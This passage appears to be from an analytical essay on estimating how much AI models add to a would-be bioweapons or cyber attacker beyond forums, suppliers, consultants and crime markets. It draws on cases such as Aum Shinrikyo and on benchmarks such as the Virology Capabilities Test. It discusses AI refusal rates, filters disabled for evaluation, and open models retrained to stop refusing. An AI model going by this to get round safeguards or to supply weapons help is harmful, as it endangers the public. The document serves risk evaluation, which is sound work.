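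Much of the delay on forums seems to come from waiting for someone who can answer to see the question. In *Nanomentoring* (2026), researchers showed people forum questions about complex software and asked them to help if they could. Participants offered an answer in 291 of 560 cases, typically taking 53 seconds to read the question and reply. When they could not help, they typically knew within half a minute. They rated the helpfulness of their own answers, so the study is better evidence about speed than about correctness. Even a model that only matched a knowledgeable stranger's reply would save a good deal of time on questions like these by giving it immediately.

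Novices may also do worse than the averages. The Ethereum study cites research that attributes most unanswered Stack Overflow questions to a failure to reach an expert, or to questions that are too short, unclear or specific. A beginner who cannot describe her symptom will write that kind of question. On the Ethereum forum, the asker's standing mattered more than the question's properties, and a newcomer has no standing. A person with a harmful aim has another reason to read rather than post, because a useful public question would have to describe the project to strangers.

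### Suppliers' support lines

Companies that sell laboratory materials and equipment usually run a free technical support line for customers. The staff know their product far better than forum users do, and they have unpublished information that can't be found with a search engine or AI model. If the student suspects a problem with her medium, for example, the supplier can look up the batch number and check whether other customers have complained about it.

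A support line covers only the company's own products. The staff can tell her that the medium is sound, but the fault is in how long she leaves her cells in an enzyme that another company may have made. When a fault lies in technique, or in how two companies' products interact, both suppliers may correctly tell her that nothing is wrong with what they sold. She would still have ruled out two causes, which is more than she would get from many web pages.

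The staff will also normally ask who she is, which institution she works for and what she is using the product for. They ask partly because the right advice depends on the application, and partly to check that she is a genuine customer. The student can answer in a minute, but somebody with a harmful aim would have to discuss the project with a company that knows the product well and may be keeping a record of the call.

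R can therefore be smaller for a malicious user than for an honest one with the same skill and money. If an evaluator lets ordinary participants call support lines with ordinary questions, the baseline will include help that a malicious user might not get, and the evaluation will understate how much AI adds for that user. Leaving support lines out will overstate it if some malicious users would get help from them. The size of either error depends on how often staff refuse or ask further questions, which an evaluator cannot learn from a company's description of its service.

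### AI answers compared with forum answers

Programming has the most direct comparisons, because Stack Overflow supplies both questions and human answers. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave 517 of its questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and checked each answer by hand against the accepted human one. Incorrect information appeared in 52% of ChatGPT's answers, and in 55% of its answers to debugging questions. In many debugging cases, ChatGPT tried to fix the wrong part of the code. It did better on popular questions (45% with errors) than on unpopular ones (58%).

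Kabir and colleagues also asked 12 programmers to judge pairs of answers. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and overlooked its errors 39% of the time, although they could run the code and search most of the web. When they preferred a wrong answer, they said it was because it was thorough and well written. The sample is small, but the result is relevant to the earlier calculation that a user with good sources had to pick the right answer 74% of the time to break even.

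GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its error rate is little evidence of how current models perform. But later comparisons could easily repeat the study's main limitation. Kabir and colleagues used accepted answers as the standard, so the forum had already succeeded on every question in the comparison. For someone willing to read the forum, a model would help mostly with questions the forum left unresolved, and the comparison includes none of those.

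*Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) gives some evidence about how much of a model's skill comes from training on the forum. It tests two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on Stack Overflow questions from before and after their training data ended. GPT-4o's average score fell from 6.97 on the older questions to 5.97 on the newer ones, and Claude's fell from 6.59 to 5.44. The study attributes the drop to memorised training data. If that is right, the models did best on the questions a reader could have looked up, so the overlap with R is large. However, the newer questions may have been harder, and the same two models scored the answers.

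A more recent test, Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues' *HelpBench* (2026), is closer to how ordinary people ask for help. Its 450 questions come from Reddit posts about digital privacy, safety and security, such as how to recover a locked account or deal with a suspicious file. The researchers reworded each post to protect its author but kept the everyday language. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each question, and 18 models answered every question five times. An automatic marker then scored the 40,500 responses.

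The average score was 82%, and the best model, GPT 5.0, reached 87%. So the models answered questions in laypeople's words fairly well, which search engines struggle to do. But 14% of responses scored below 65%, and on 7% of the questions all 18 models averaged below that mark. In one of the failures, a user with a frozen account mentioned having just spent half an hour creating four new ones. Security systems commonly treat creating several accounts as a warning sign, so the new accounts were probably making things worse, but most of the responses didn't point this out.

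The 82% figure needs careful reading because the marking scheme gives responses credit for avoiding harmful or mistaken statements. In the sample scheme that Meiklejohn and colleagues print, 8 of the 21 points for factual content are awarded this way, so a blank answer would earn 38% of the factual-content points. They also chose questions with enough context to be answered in a single reply, which would have ruled out the student's first attempt, "My cells die".

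For marginal uplift, the larger gap is that *HelpBench* does not score the replies that the original posters received on Reddit, so it does not show that AI gives better help than forums. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention that their marking schemes rarely relied on advice from Reddit because of "its limited utility and accuracy". This informed opinion from specialists suggests the models might do better in a direct comparison, but it is not a measurement. A model that scores 82% adds a lot if the typical thread would score 50%, but very little if the best reply in each thread would score 85%.

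### When people stop asking in public

Forums only work while people use them, and many programmers have stopped. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, gives these monthly counts from Stack Exchange's public database:

| Month | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
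| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions. Moderators and users have had longer to delete the older ones, so the true fall is probably steeper than the recorded one.

The number of questions had almost halved before ChatGPT appeared, so AI did not cause all of this decline. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports that many users also blame hostile moderation. To isolate ChatGPT's effect, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four sites where ChatGPT was less of a substitute. Two were programming forums for Russian and Chinese users, who had restricted access to ChatGPT, and two were about mathematics, at which ChatGPT was then poor. Within six months of ChatGPT's release,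 posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. The paper treats this as a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites too.

Answers fell along with questions. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) compares equal periods before and after the release and finds 22% fewer answers and 26% fewer questions with an accepted answer. It has no comparison sites, so some of the drop reflects a decline that had already begun before the release.

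The remaining questions are harder. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 6.7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The loss of basic questions was concentrated in topics the forum had already covered heavily, where models also have the most material to learn from. People seem to have started asking AI the questions it answers well, while still asking the others in public.

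Stack Overflow must now receive fewer advanced questions, because its total number of questions has shrunk so much. Han and colleagues conclude that complex and less common knowledge persists, but this is true only of its share of questions. If their Python percentages held for all of Stack Overflow, the site would have received about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,200 in December 2025, a fall of 86%. Someone with a hard, new problem now has far fewer recent threads to read.

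Stack Overflow disputes predictions that it is dying. Its senior vice-president of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argues that they "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". This is a fair point about old answers, because the archive is still there and will lose value only gradually, as tools change and nobody writes about the new ones. But new questions need people to answer them, and the number of people doing so can fall much faster.

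All of this could raise an AI model's measured addition even if the model stayed the same. In the earlier example of a hundred faults, search fixed 40 and forums fixed 10 more, and the model added 23 for a person who had both. Suppose that 6 of the 10 forum fixes came from posting a new question and 4 from old threads, and that the model can also fix 4 of the 6 and 3 of the 4. Now suppose nobody replies to new questions any more:

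| | Fixed without AI | Fixed with AI | Model's addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active forum | 50 | 73 | 23 |
| Archive only | 44 | 71 | 27 |

The model's addition rises by 4 fixed faults, although the model has not changed. Its user can fix 2 fewer faults than before, because the forum used to solve some problems that the model can't. An evaluator who looked only at the last column would report that the model had become more dangerous, even though its users had become slightly less capable.

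The right figure depends on the counterfactual. If AI assistants emptied the forum, it would still be busy in a world without them, and the model adds 23 compared with that world. For measuring what one more model adds today, R includes the older models, and the addition may be much smaller than either figure. An internet-only group that could post on today's forums would have the quiet forum and no AI model, which matches neither counterfactual and gives the highest of the three figures in this example.

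It is less clear whether this has distorted any real result. Where participants may read forums but not post, as in the 2025 laboratory trial, they never had the 6 extra fixes, so the loss of replies affects them only through the slow ageing of the archive. AI summaries inside search engines have the opposite effect. The steepest decline is in programming, and Han and colleagues note that Reddit has not seen a comparable fall. Stack Overflow's figures do not show whether laboratory scientists have stopped asking each other for help.

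The loss of public answers could eventually make the models worse too. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that future models will have less public human writing to learn from, although companies can also learn from their own users' conversations. If models keep doing worse on questions that nobody has discussed in public, R and the model would both get worse at the newest problems, and the gap between them could grow or shrink.

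An evaluator could check for a shifting baseline by keeping one old model unchanged and retesting it every year or two on the same harmless faults, with new participants of similar skill. If the measured benefit of adding the model grew by more than chance would explain, either the baseline or the way people use the model must have changed.

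## Hired experts and contract researchers

In the example of a hundred faults, a hired expert fixed 25 that search and forums could not. The expert may have read only what the client could have found online. The client pays mostly for the expert's attention to one particular failure.

Suppose the student with the dying cells hires a consultant who has grown such cells for years. He starts by asking which cells they are, how soon after the move they die, and whether the survivors look normal. He bases each new question on her previous answers, so she doesn't have to know in advance which details matter. A chatbot can do this too, if it asks questions before giving an answer.

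Then he watches her work. She has told him she leaves the cells in the enzyme for three minutes, as the protocol says, and she believes it. But she starts the timer only after putting the bottle away and labelling the new flasks, so the actual time is closer to six minutes. A more careful description would not have helped, because she would have repeated the same wrong number. He shows her how to watch under the microscope for the moment when the cells loosen, and corrects her while she tries it. Finally, he moves one batch himself. If his cells live and hers die, with the same medium and incubator, her technique is probably at fault.

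Some of this help no longer requires a person in the room. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models can now give tailored advice in real time over video and audio. A model watching through a camera might notice the late timer if the student began filming early enough, but it couldn't take the flask from her and do the step.

### Advice, a finished step or a colleague

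A consultant gives advice and leaves the client to do the work. An AI model does much the same, so it is likely to add less when measured against a baseline that includes a consultant.

A contract laboratory performs a step for a fee and sends back the result. The student would receive living cells but still not know why her own had died. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, points out that someone who outsources one part of a project still has to do the others. The handover can also cause a new problem, for instance if the cells are damaged in transit.

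An AI model does not replace this service, and the two can even reinforce each other. In the six-fault project described earlier, a person fixes each fault with probability 0.70, or 0.78 with the model. If a contract laboratory reliably takes over one of the six steps, the person's chance of finishing rises from 12% to 17% without the model and from 23% to 29% with it. The model therefore adds about 12 percentage points for someone who uses the laboratory and 11 for someone who doesn't, so an evaluator can't assume that hired help always reduces the value of AI.

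A recruited team member is more useful than a consultant who visits for an afternoon, because he stays for months, sees every failure and may notice a symptom that nobody thought to mention. But he also learns what the project is for, which makes him a greater risk to a group with something to hide.

### Finding someone who will help

Consultants usually charge by the hour or the day, contract laboratories quote a price for each job, and a colleague needs a salary or some other reason to stay. A funded laboratory often loses less by paying for help than by letting a project stall, but a student usually can't afford it.

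Finding the right expert can take longer than getting the advice. A client has to know what kind of specialist to look for, which requires part of the diagnosis. If the student thinks her medium is at fault, she might hire a chemist, when anyone who handles cells every day would spot her mistake within an hour. If finding someone and agreeing on terms takes three weeks, she could have run ten of her two-day experiments in that time.

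Specialists can also refuse. An honest client with an ordinary problem can then ask someone else, but a person with a harmful aim creates a witness each time they approach a specialist. Like a supplier's support staff, a competent consultant asks what the work is for. The answers help the consultant give more useful advice than a protocol can, but the consultant may also notice when an answer doesn't make sense. Contract laboratories commonly check who their customers are. Any of these specialists or companies may mention a worrying request to a colleague or report it to the police.

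The thousands of biology doctorates that American universities award each year therefore show how much expertise exists, but not how much of it a malicious person could obtain. An evaluator can allow for the difference with one more number. Let q be the chance that somebody who wants the expert's help actually gets it. In the hundred-fault example, a person who also has search and forums then fixes 50 + 25q faults on average without the model and 73 + 10q with it, since the model leaves the expert only 10 faults to add. The model's addition is therefore

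(73 + 10q) − (50 + 25q) = 23 − 15q

The model adds 9.5 fixes for an honest client with q = 0.9 and 21.5 for a malicious client with q = 0.1, although the model and the faults are the same. Estimating q is the hard part, because refusals leave few public traces and an evaluator can't reasonably ask real specialists to help with a harmful project.

### AI providers refuse too

The calculation so far assumes that the AI model always helps. Companies that host models train them to refuse dangerous requests. They also check conversations automatically, keep records, close accounts and can report users. If a malicious user has the same probability m of getting the model's help whether or not he finds an expert, the model adds m(23 − 15q). With m = 0.5 and q = 0.1, this is about 11, not far above the honest client's 9.5.

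Evidence on m is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes safeguards as improved but still imperfect. Peter Bergen, writing in the terrorism journal *CTC Sentinel* (2026), cites a test in which the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen supplied information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with making such a weapon or planning an attack. These proportions don't translate directly into m. A user who can switch between models needs only one that helps, which would make m higher. But someone who asks for help with failures over several months gives a provider many more chances to notice than a tester who asks a few questions.

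Open models that people run on their own computers remove most of this friction, because the developer sees no conversations and has no account to close. Developers train many open models to refuse, but anyone with the weights can train them further, so m may be close to 1 for a determined user. However, open models have tended to be weaker than the best closed ones, and a weaker model would fix fewer than 23 of the faults that search and forums leave.

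An evaluator who reports a single marginal uplift for "a malicious user" has implicitly chosen values for q and m. If the test model answers every question and the participants have no expert, the evaluator has set m to 1 and q to 0, which gives the highest figure the formula allows.

### Hired help in cybercrime

Criminals who attack computers can often buy the skills they lack. In what police call crime-as-a-service, one group writes malicious software, another sells access to networks it has broken into, and others launder the money. Much ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works this way. Its developers lend the program to "affiliates" for a share of the ransom, and some offer technical support.

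This kind of trade is easier than hiring a biologist for a harmful project. The buyer and seller don't have to meet. The same program can work on many victims' machines, while a laboratory procedure may need adjusting for each new room. The seller also knows from the start that the purpose is criminal, so the buyer reveals little by asking. These differences all raise q in the formula. If q were 0.8, the model would add 11 fixes per hundred faults, compared with 21.5 when q is 0.1.

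AI may therefore add less in cybercrime than in biology, at least for a criminal who would have used the market anyway. But not everyone can use the market, because sellers cheat buyers, police infiltrate the forums, and some groups accept only affiliates who can show experience. AI might also help sellers offer more for a lower price. An evaluator who compared buyers with and without a model would miss that effect, because the buyers without the model would benefit too.

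Current models can also carry out parts of a cyberattack themselves, so a baseline for cyber should include contractors hired to do the work as well as consultants hired to give advice. A test that scores only a model's advice would leave out a growing part of what the model adds.

### Aum Shinrikyo had money and a virologist

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a group that could afford expertise and still failed at biological weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with former members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, summarises the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician. Yet its biological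 attacks appear to have harmed nobody. Its nerve-gas attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

The cult had a virologist but was trying to work with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented the study. A suitably trained chemist, he said, can follow the recipe. Olvera counts microbiologists among the cult's specialists, but Bleek says the head of the programme was not one. An evaluator who wrote "has a biologist with doctoral training" into this group's baseline would have credited it with help it didn't have.

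The cult had the money to hire a bacteriologist, but it feared attracting attention. Bleek reports that it avoided legitimate suppliers of biological material, presumably because investigators could have traced a purchase after an attack. An outside consultant would have carried a similar risk. In 1990, after police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It resumed its biological work in 1992.

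The cult also had trouble getting honest reports of its failures. According to CNAS, the leaders who ran the projects exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder. Neither a human nor an AI can give useful advice about a failed experiment if told that it succeeded.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) suggests that the cult's virologist might have succeeded with an AI laboratory assistant that gave tailored instructions and helped with troubleshooting. This is possible, but the case can't settle it. Bleek thinks that several separate problems prevented a successful attack. If so, an adviser who solved one would have left the cult stuck at the next. The failure also doesn't show that others would have failed, since Bleek blames the cult's bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task.

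Even a willing expert may contribute little. Before the attacks of September 2001, Osama bin Laden met a Pakistani nuclear scientist whose government had dismissed him for his militant views. According to CTC Sentinel, the scientist sketched a bomb design, but it was still very far from a bomb. Other attackers already have the expertise, so a baseline built around novices would not describe them. The FBI concluded that a US government biological weapons researcher, acting alone, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

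### The Soviet plant that had the instructions

State programmes give clearer evidence of how much an on-site expert helps. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how a Soviet institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a production plant in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not make the weapon from these, and they filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the Russian institute came to work beside them. Even then, adapting the process to the plant's equipment, staff and surroundings took three more years of experiments. Production took five years to achieve, and the product differed from the original.

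This is about as close as the history comes to a before-and-after test of expert help. The staff already had the documents and the material, and then people who had done the work arrived. But other things must also have changed over the five years, and the plant's staff were learning all the time. The visitors also worked for the same government and came from the facility that had designed the weapon, so a private client could hardly hire their equivalent.

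The scale was also unusual. The Soviet state wanted reliable production in large quantities, and *Restricted Science* reports that another of its biological projects took 20 years and teams at three institutes. Someone with a smaller aim might need much less know-how. Historians also can't study undiscovered projects, so the known cases may not be typical.

Above all, nobody in these cases could ask a document a question. The plant's staff had written instructions and, later, visiting experts, but nothing in between. An AI model falls somewhere between the two, and we can't tell from the Soviet experience whether one would have saved the staff four years or four weeks.

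### Can an expert put it into words?

How far AI can replace a specialist depends partly on how much of the specialist's tacit knowledge can be put into words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tacit-knowledge questions as ones a person could answer only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field, and troubleshooting questions as ones whose answers are known only to people who have tried the protocol. The tested models beat most individual experts on this set but not the experts' consensus. The test is multiple choice, however, so someone had already put the know-how into words.

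*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) argues that safety assessments overestimate tacit knowledge as a barrier. Its main example is the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training, but he learned difficult chemical syntheses from online sources and kept a record of his work. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary of their argument, the record shows that he repeatedly troubleshot unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory manipulations researchers use with animal viruses.

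The man succeeded without an AI model, so his case shows what a determined novice could already achieve with R. If many people could do the same, tacit knowledge would be a weak barrier, but AI's marginal uplift would be little more than speed. The uplift would be large only if such persistence is rare and a model can make up for the lack of it. One success doesn't show how rare it is, because people who gave up after a few failures seldom leave a record for researchers to study.

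It was also a chemical project, and Danzig's remark about recipes suggests that chemistry may be easier to teach oneself. Bleek notes that the same man advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, though no evidence has emerged that he acquired the ability to make them.

Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from purchased synthetic DNA, and judged their guidance accurate. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* cites interviews with a team that had done such an experiment. The interviews indicate that repeating it is slow and difficult even for virologists who know the system. The two findings are compatible, because the dialogues tested whether the guidance was accurate, and someone with accurate guidance can still fail.

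SecureBio, which builds biological tests for AI models, leans towards Brent and McKelvey's view. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, written as he stepped down as head of SecureBio's AI group, Donoughe calls the amount of truly tacit expertise an open empirical question. But he says his group has found that scientists tend to overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into usable form, though he gives no figures. If he is right, historians should be a little wary of what weapons scientists say about their own craft. That caution would apply to part of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research, which includes an oral history of the American and Soviet programmes, as she explains in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. However, interviewees' overestimates can't explain the delay in Kazakhstan, which actually happened.

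Part of the dispute is about what "tacit knowledge" covers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) divides it into weak, somatic and communal types. Weak tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, such as a small change to a protocol. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* predicts that AI will help with the weak type but do little for somatic knowledge, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette.

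The definitions differ on communal knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* describes it as the meeting of several fields of expertise, which a model trained on all those fields might well supply. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley defines it as what a team has learned by working together, which no single member fully possesses and which tends to disappear when the team splits up. A model could not have learned this from text, because no text contains it.

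She also doubts that beginners can recognise wrong AI advice, and adds that even correct instructions need adapting to local water, equipment and materials. Her point about adaptation applies most strongly to printed protocols. A model in conversation can ask what equipment the user has and change its advice, as long as the user can see and report the difference that matters. The student couldn't have reported her late timer, because she didn't know about it.

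Lab work also takes manual skill. Olvera writes that students sometimes need more than fifty attempts at pipetting before it works, and that biologists learn by failing while someone experienced watches. A reader who has worked with DNA commented on her essay that this was a slight exaggeration, and that basic coordination and knowledge of the instrument are enough for most solutions. The two may have different procedures in mind. The student's enzyme step needs timing more than dexterity, and she could learn it from good advice once someone had found the fault.

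Robots could do some of the manual work. SecureBio reports in the same post that a liquid-handling robot assembled DNA from an AI-generated protocol. Olvera replies, in effect, that today's automated laboratories suit particular projects and that experts have to calibrate them for each new workflow. For now, a person who has such a robot probably also has access to those experts.

Revill and Jefferson argued, well before chatbots, that information technology had already eroded some tacit knowledge, so AI should not get credit for everything now available in words or pictures. Because instructional videos are part of R, a model adds know-how only where it explains something the user would not have learned from them, or applies what they teach to a failure the user couldn't interpret.

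### The resources side by side

The entries below describe typical cases. Delays and costs for hired help vary widely, and the figures here are rough estimates. "The user's own data" means symptoms, results, photographs and samples from the failed attempt.

| Resource | Cost | Delay | Back-and-forth | Access to the user's own data | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and papers | Free or low | Minutes | None | None | Little beyond download records |
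| Search engines and videos | Free | Minutes, plus reading time | None, apart from built-in AI | Only the words of the search | Search records |
| Old forum threads | Free | Minutes | None | None | Browsing records |
| New forum question | Free | Minutes to days, or no answer | Some, if anyone replies | Whatever the user posts | Public |
| Supplier's support line | Usually free to customers | Hours to days | Good, about the supplier's products | What the user reports, plus the supplier's batch records | Staff may ask about identity and purpose |
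| Consultant | Hourly or daily fee | Days to weeks to hire | Extensive | Can inspect the work in person | Specialist may refuse or report |
| Contract laboratory | Fee for each job | Weeks | Mostly about the order | Handles the samples directly | Company may check the customer, refuse or report |
| Recruited team member | Salary or shared cause | Weeks to months to recruit, then little | Constant | Nearly everything | Knows the project and may leave or inform |
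| AI model hosted by a company | Free or a subscription | Seconds | Extensive | Text, images and video that the user supplies | Provider may keep records, refuse or report |
| Open AI model run locally | A suitable computer | Seconds to minutes | Extensive | As for a hosted model, if it accepts images and video | No provider sees the conversation |

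## Comparing answers to diagnostic questions

The table above does not show how often each source's advice is right. The cheapest way to find out is to write up failed experiments as questions, put them to models and human specialists, and compare the scores. This requires no laboratory, and evaluators can test a new model before its release. On the best-known tests of this kind, models now score well above specialists. It is less clear what that means for marginal uplift, because the tests do not involve the person whose experiment has failed.

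### The Virology Capabilities Test

Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical work with viruses, and many include a picture. According to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks AI scores, each question describes a laboratory situation, and the test-taker must say what went wrong or what to do next. The question writers looked for knowledge that matters for competent work but is hard to find on the web, and other experts reviewed the questions. SecureBio, which helped develop the test, says it covers methods with both harmful and harmless uses but excludes overtly hazardous material.

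Each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. According to Zhang et al., the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except LLMs and colleagues. They averaged about 22%. OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, outscored 94% of them, even on questions in their own specialities.

The virologists' average score of 22% understates their knowledge, because an answer counts as correct only if they judge every statement in the question correctly. If a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly with probability 0.74, she gets the whole question right with probability 0.74⁵, or about 22%. (This assumes that her mistakes are independent, and real questions can have from four to ten statements.) So the experts may have judged most of the statements correctly.

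Models have improved since then. TakeoverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, the highest result SecureBio had recorded. The model outscored every expert who had taken the test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. Anthropic still uses the VCT. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety document published with a release) lists the test among three automated evaluations of help with known biological weapons.

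SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off, so the score measures what the model can do rather than what a member of the public would get from it. Models rarely refuse VCT questions, and GPT-5.5 refused none. But Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of a related SecureBio test about dangerous human pathogens. When a model refuses this many questions, SecureBio also scores it on only the ones it answered. If it got 70% of those right, its user would still get correct answers to less than 7% of the whole test.

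The choice of questions also matters. The writers wanted questions that a web search would not easily answer, so the VCT resembles the lower rows of the hundred-fault table, where search has already failed. Most of a good model's score on such questions is an addition to what search provides, but the model may add far less on ordinary faults. If a model adds 30 percentage points on hard faults and 2 on ordinary ones, and one fault in ten is hard, it adds about 5 points on average. To estimate how much a model adds across a whole project from its VCT score, an evaluator needs to know what share of the project's faults are hard, which the test can't measure.

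### What "90% better" measures

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The institute reports that the best systems are "up to 90% better than human experts" at troubleshooting support for laboratory experiments.

This figure compares scores on a written test. The experts, who had doctorates or equivalent professional experience, scored 44% on the biology troubleshooting questions. A score almost 90% higher is a little over 80%, a difference of nearly 40 percentage points. Nobody tried out the answers, so the figure doesn't measure how many more faults people fix when they follow the AI's advice.

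Unlike the VCT, which gives respondents a list of statements to tick, this test asks for answers in their own words, which is closer to how a consultant gives advice. The institute uses a set of LLMs to mark the answers, and says that checking the quality of their marking is still a significant focus of its work. Depending on the marking scheme, an answer that lists eight causes, one of them correct, might earn most of the marks, even though a user would still have to work out which to try first.

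The result also depends on what the experts could look up. If they answered from memory, the model's 40-point lead may not hold against a hired specialist, who would normally check a reference or two before giving advice.

The institute's picture-based questions are closer to the situation of the student with the dying cells. The question writers started from problems a novice would meet while following a protocol, such as contamination or a confusing instrument reading, and worded the questions as a novice might. Experts averaged between 42% and 64% on three such tasks. Until recently, the models' answers were far worse than those a PhD student in a relevant laboratory would have given, but in mid-2025 models outscored the experts for the first time. This matters to novices because a photograph can show details they would not have thought to mention, such as round, floating cells.

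The institute cites internal laboratory studies as evidence that these skills carry over into practice. In those studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, or they may have been more persistent people who asked more questions and would have done better anyway.

### From beating an expert to adding to one

Suppose VCT scores were chances of fixing a fault, with the expert at 22% and the model at 52%. The overlap between the faults they could fix is unknown. The model would add 30 percentage points to the expert's success rate if it fixed every fault the expert could fix, and 52 points if they never fixed the same fault.

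In the earlier example, search, forums and an expert together fixed more faults than the model did, so the model might have added nothing. Here it adds at least 30 percentage points if the user chooses well between the two answers, or even if she always believes the model, which would take her from 22% to 52%. So when a model scores far above a specialist on the same questions, an evaluator can put a lower limit on what it adds without measuring the overlap. This is fairly strong evidence that, for a single written question, AI adds something for a person who can already hire an expert.

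A consultation involves more than answering a single written question, though. Whoever wrote the question had already noticed the symptom and decided which details to include. The student's consultant found her late timer by watching her work. A written question about her cells would either mention the timer, making the diagnosis easy, or omit it, making the diagnosis nearly impossible. Neither version would test the expert's ability to find the timer problem.

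The VCT's rules also prevent experts from consulting colleagues, which specialists do all the time. This may matter a good deal, since OpenAI's open models beat most individual experts on the company's tacit-knowledge questions but did not beat the experts' consensus.

A test with one answer per question doesn't measure how well an expert or a model does after the first diagnosis fails. Suppose an expert's first diagnosis has a 22% chance of being right, and after each failed retry he inspects the new samples and has another 22% chance. Over four visits, he would find the fault with probability 1 − 0.78⁴, or 63%, which is better than the model's 52% with a single answer. But the client can also go back to the model, and if it had a 52% chance each time, it would reach 95% after four rounds. Both chances would probably fall from one round to the next, because a fault that survives two diagnoses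 is likely to be difficult. The expert's might fall more slowly, since he can pick up the flask and look for something nobody has mentioned.

Specialists who have worked with a model for longer give it more mixed reviews than its benchmark scores would suggest. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to develop scenarios of catastrophic misuse with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 3 means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. These experts were planning whole projects rather than diagnosing single faults, so their ratings don't contradict the test scores, but they do suggest that a model can do very well on well-defined questions and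 still be only fairly helpful on a larger project.

Anthropic also ran an exercise that measured how much a specialist adds to a model. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using LLMs, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant diseases and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored only slightly higher, and the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Because all five teams had the model, the exercise can't show how much the model adds to a specialist, although seven of the nine participants believed that they could not have finished without it. Five teams is also a very small sample, and the exercise was done only on paper.

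### Novices with a model and novices with a search engine

Zhang and colleagues' study, which Scale AI ran with SecureBio and published in February 2026, comes closer to measuring marginal uplift because people with and without AI worked on the same kinds of problem. The study defines novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments.

Ten participants, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, answered the question-and-answer sets over two months, alternating between tasks with LLMs and tasks without. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, did the longer computer-based tasks, and each worked only with LLMs or only without them. Time limits across the eight task sets ranged from 90 minutes for a VCT question to 13 hours for the longest virology exercise. Participants with LLMs could consult several,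 including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those without could search the web but had to use a view of Google that hides its AI summaries.

The overall odds ratio, discussed earlier, was 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with only the web and 27.7% with LLMs, while the experts scored 22.2%. The table shows the accuracy per statement that would produce each score, again assuming five independent statements per question. The last row is SecureBio's result for GPT-5.5, which came out after the study.

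| Who answered | VCT score | Equivalent accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the web | 5.1% | 55% |
| Experts without AI | 22.2% | 74% |
| Novices with LLMs | 27.7% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) alone | 52.0% | 88% |

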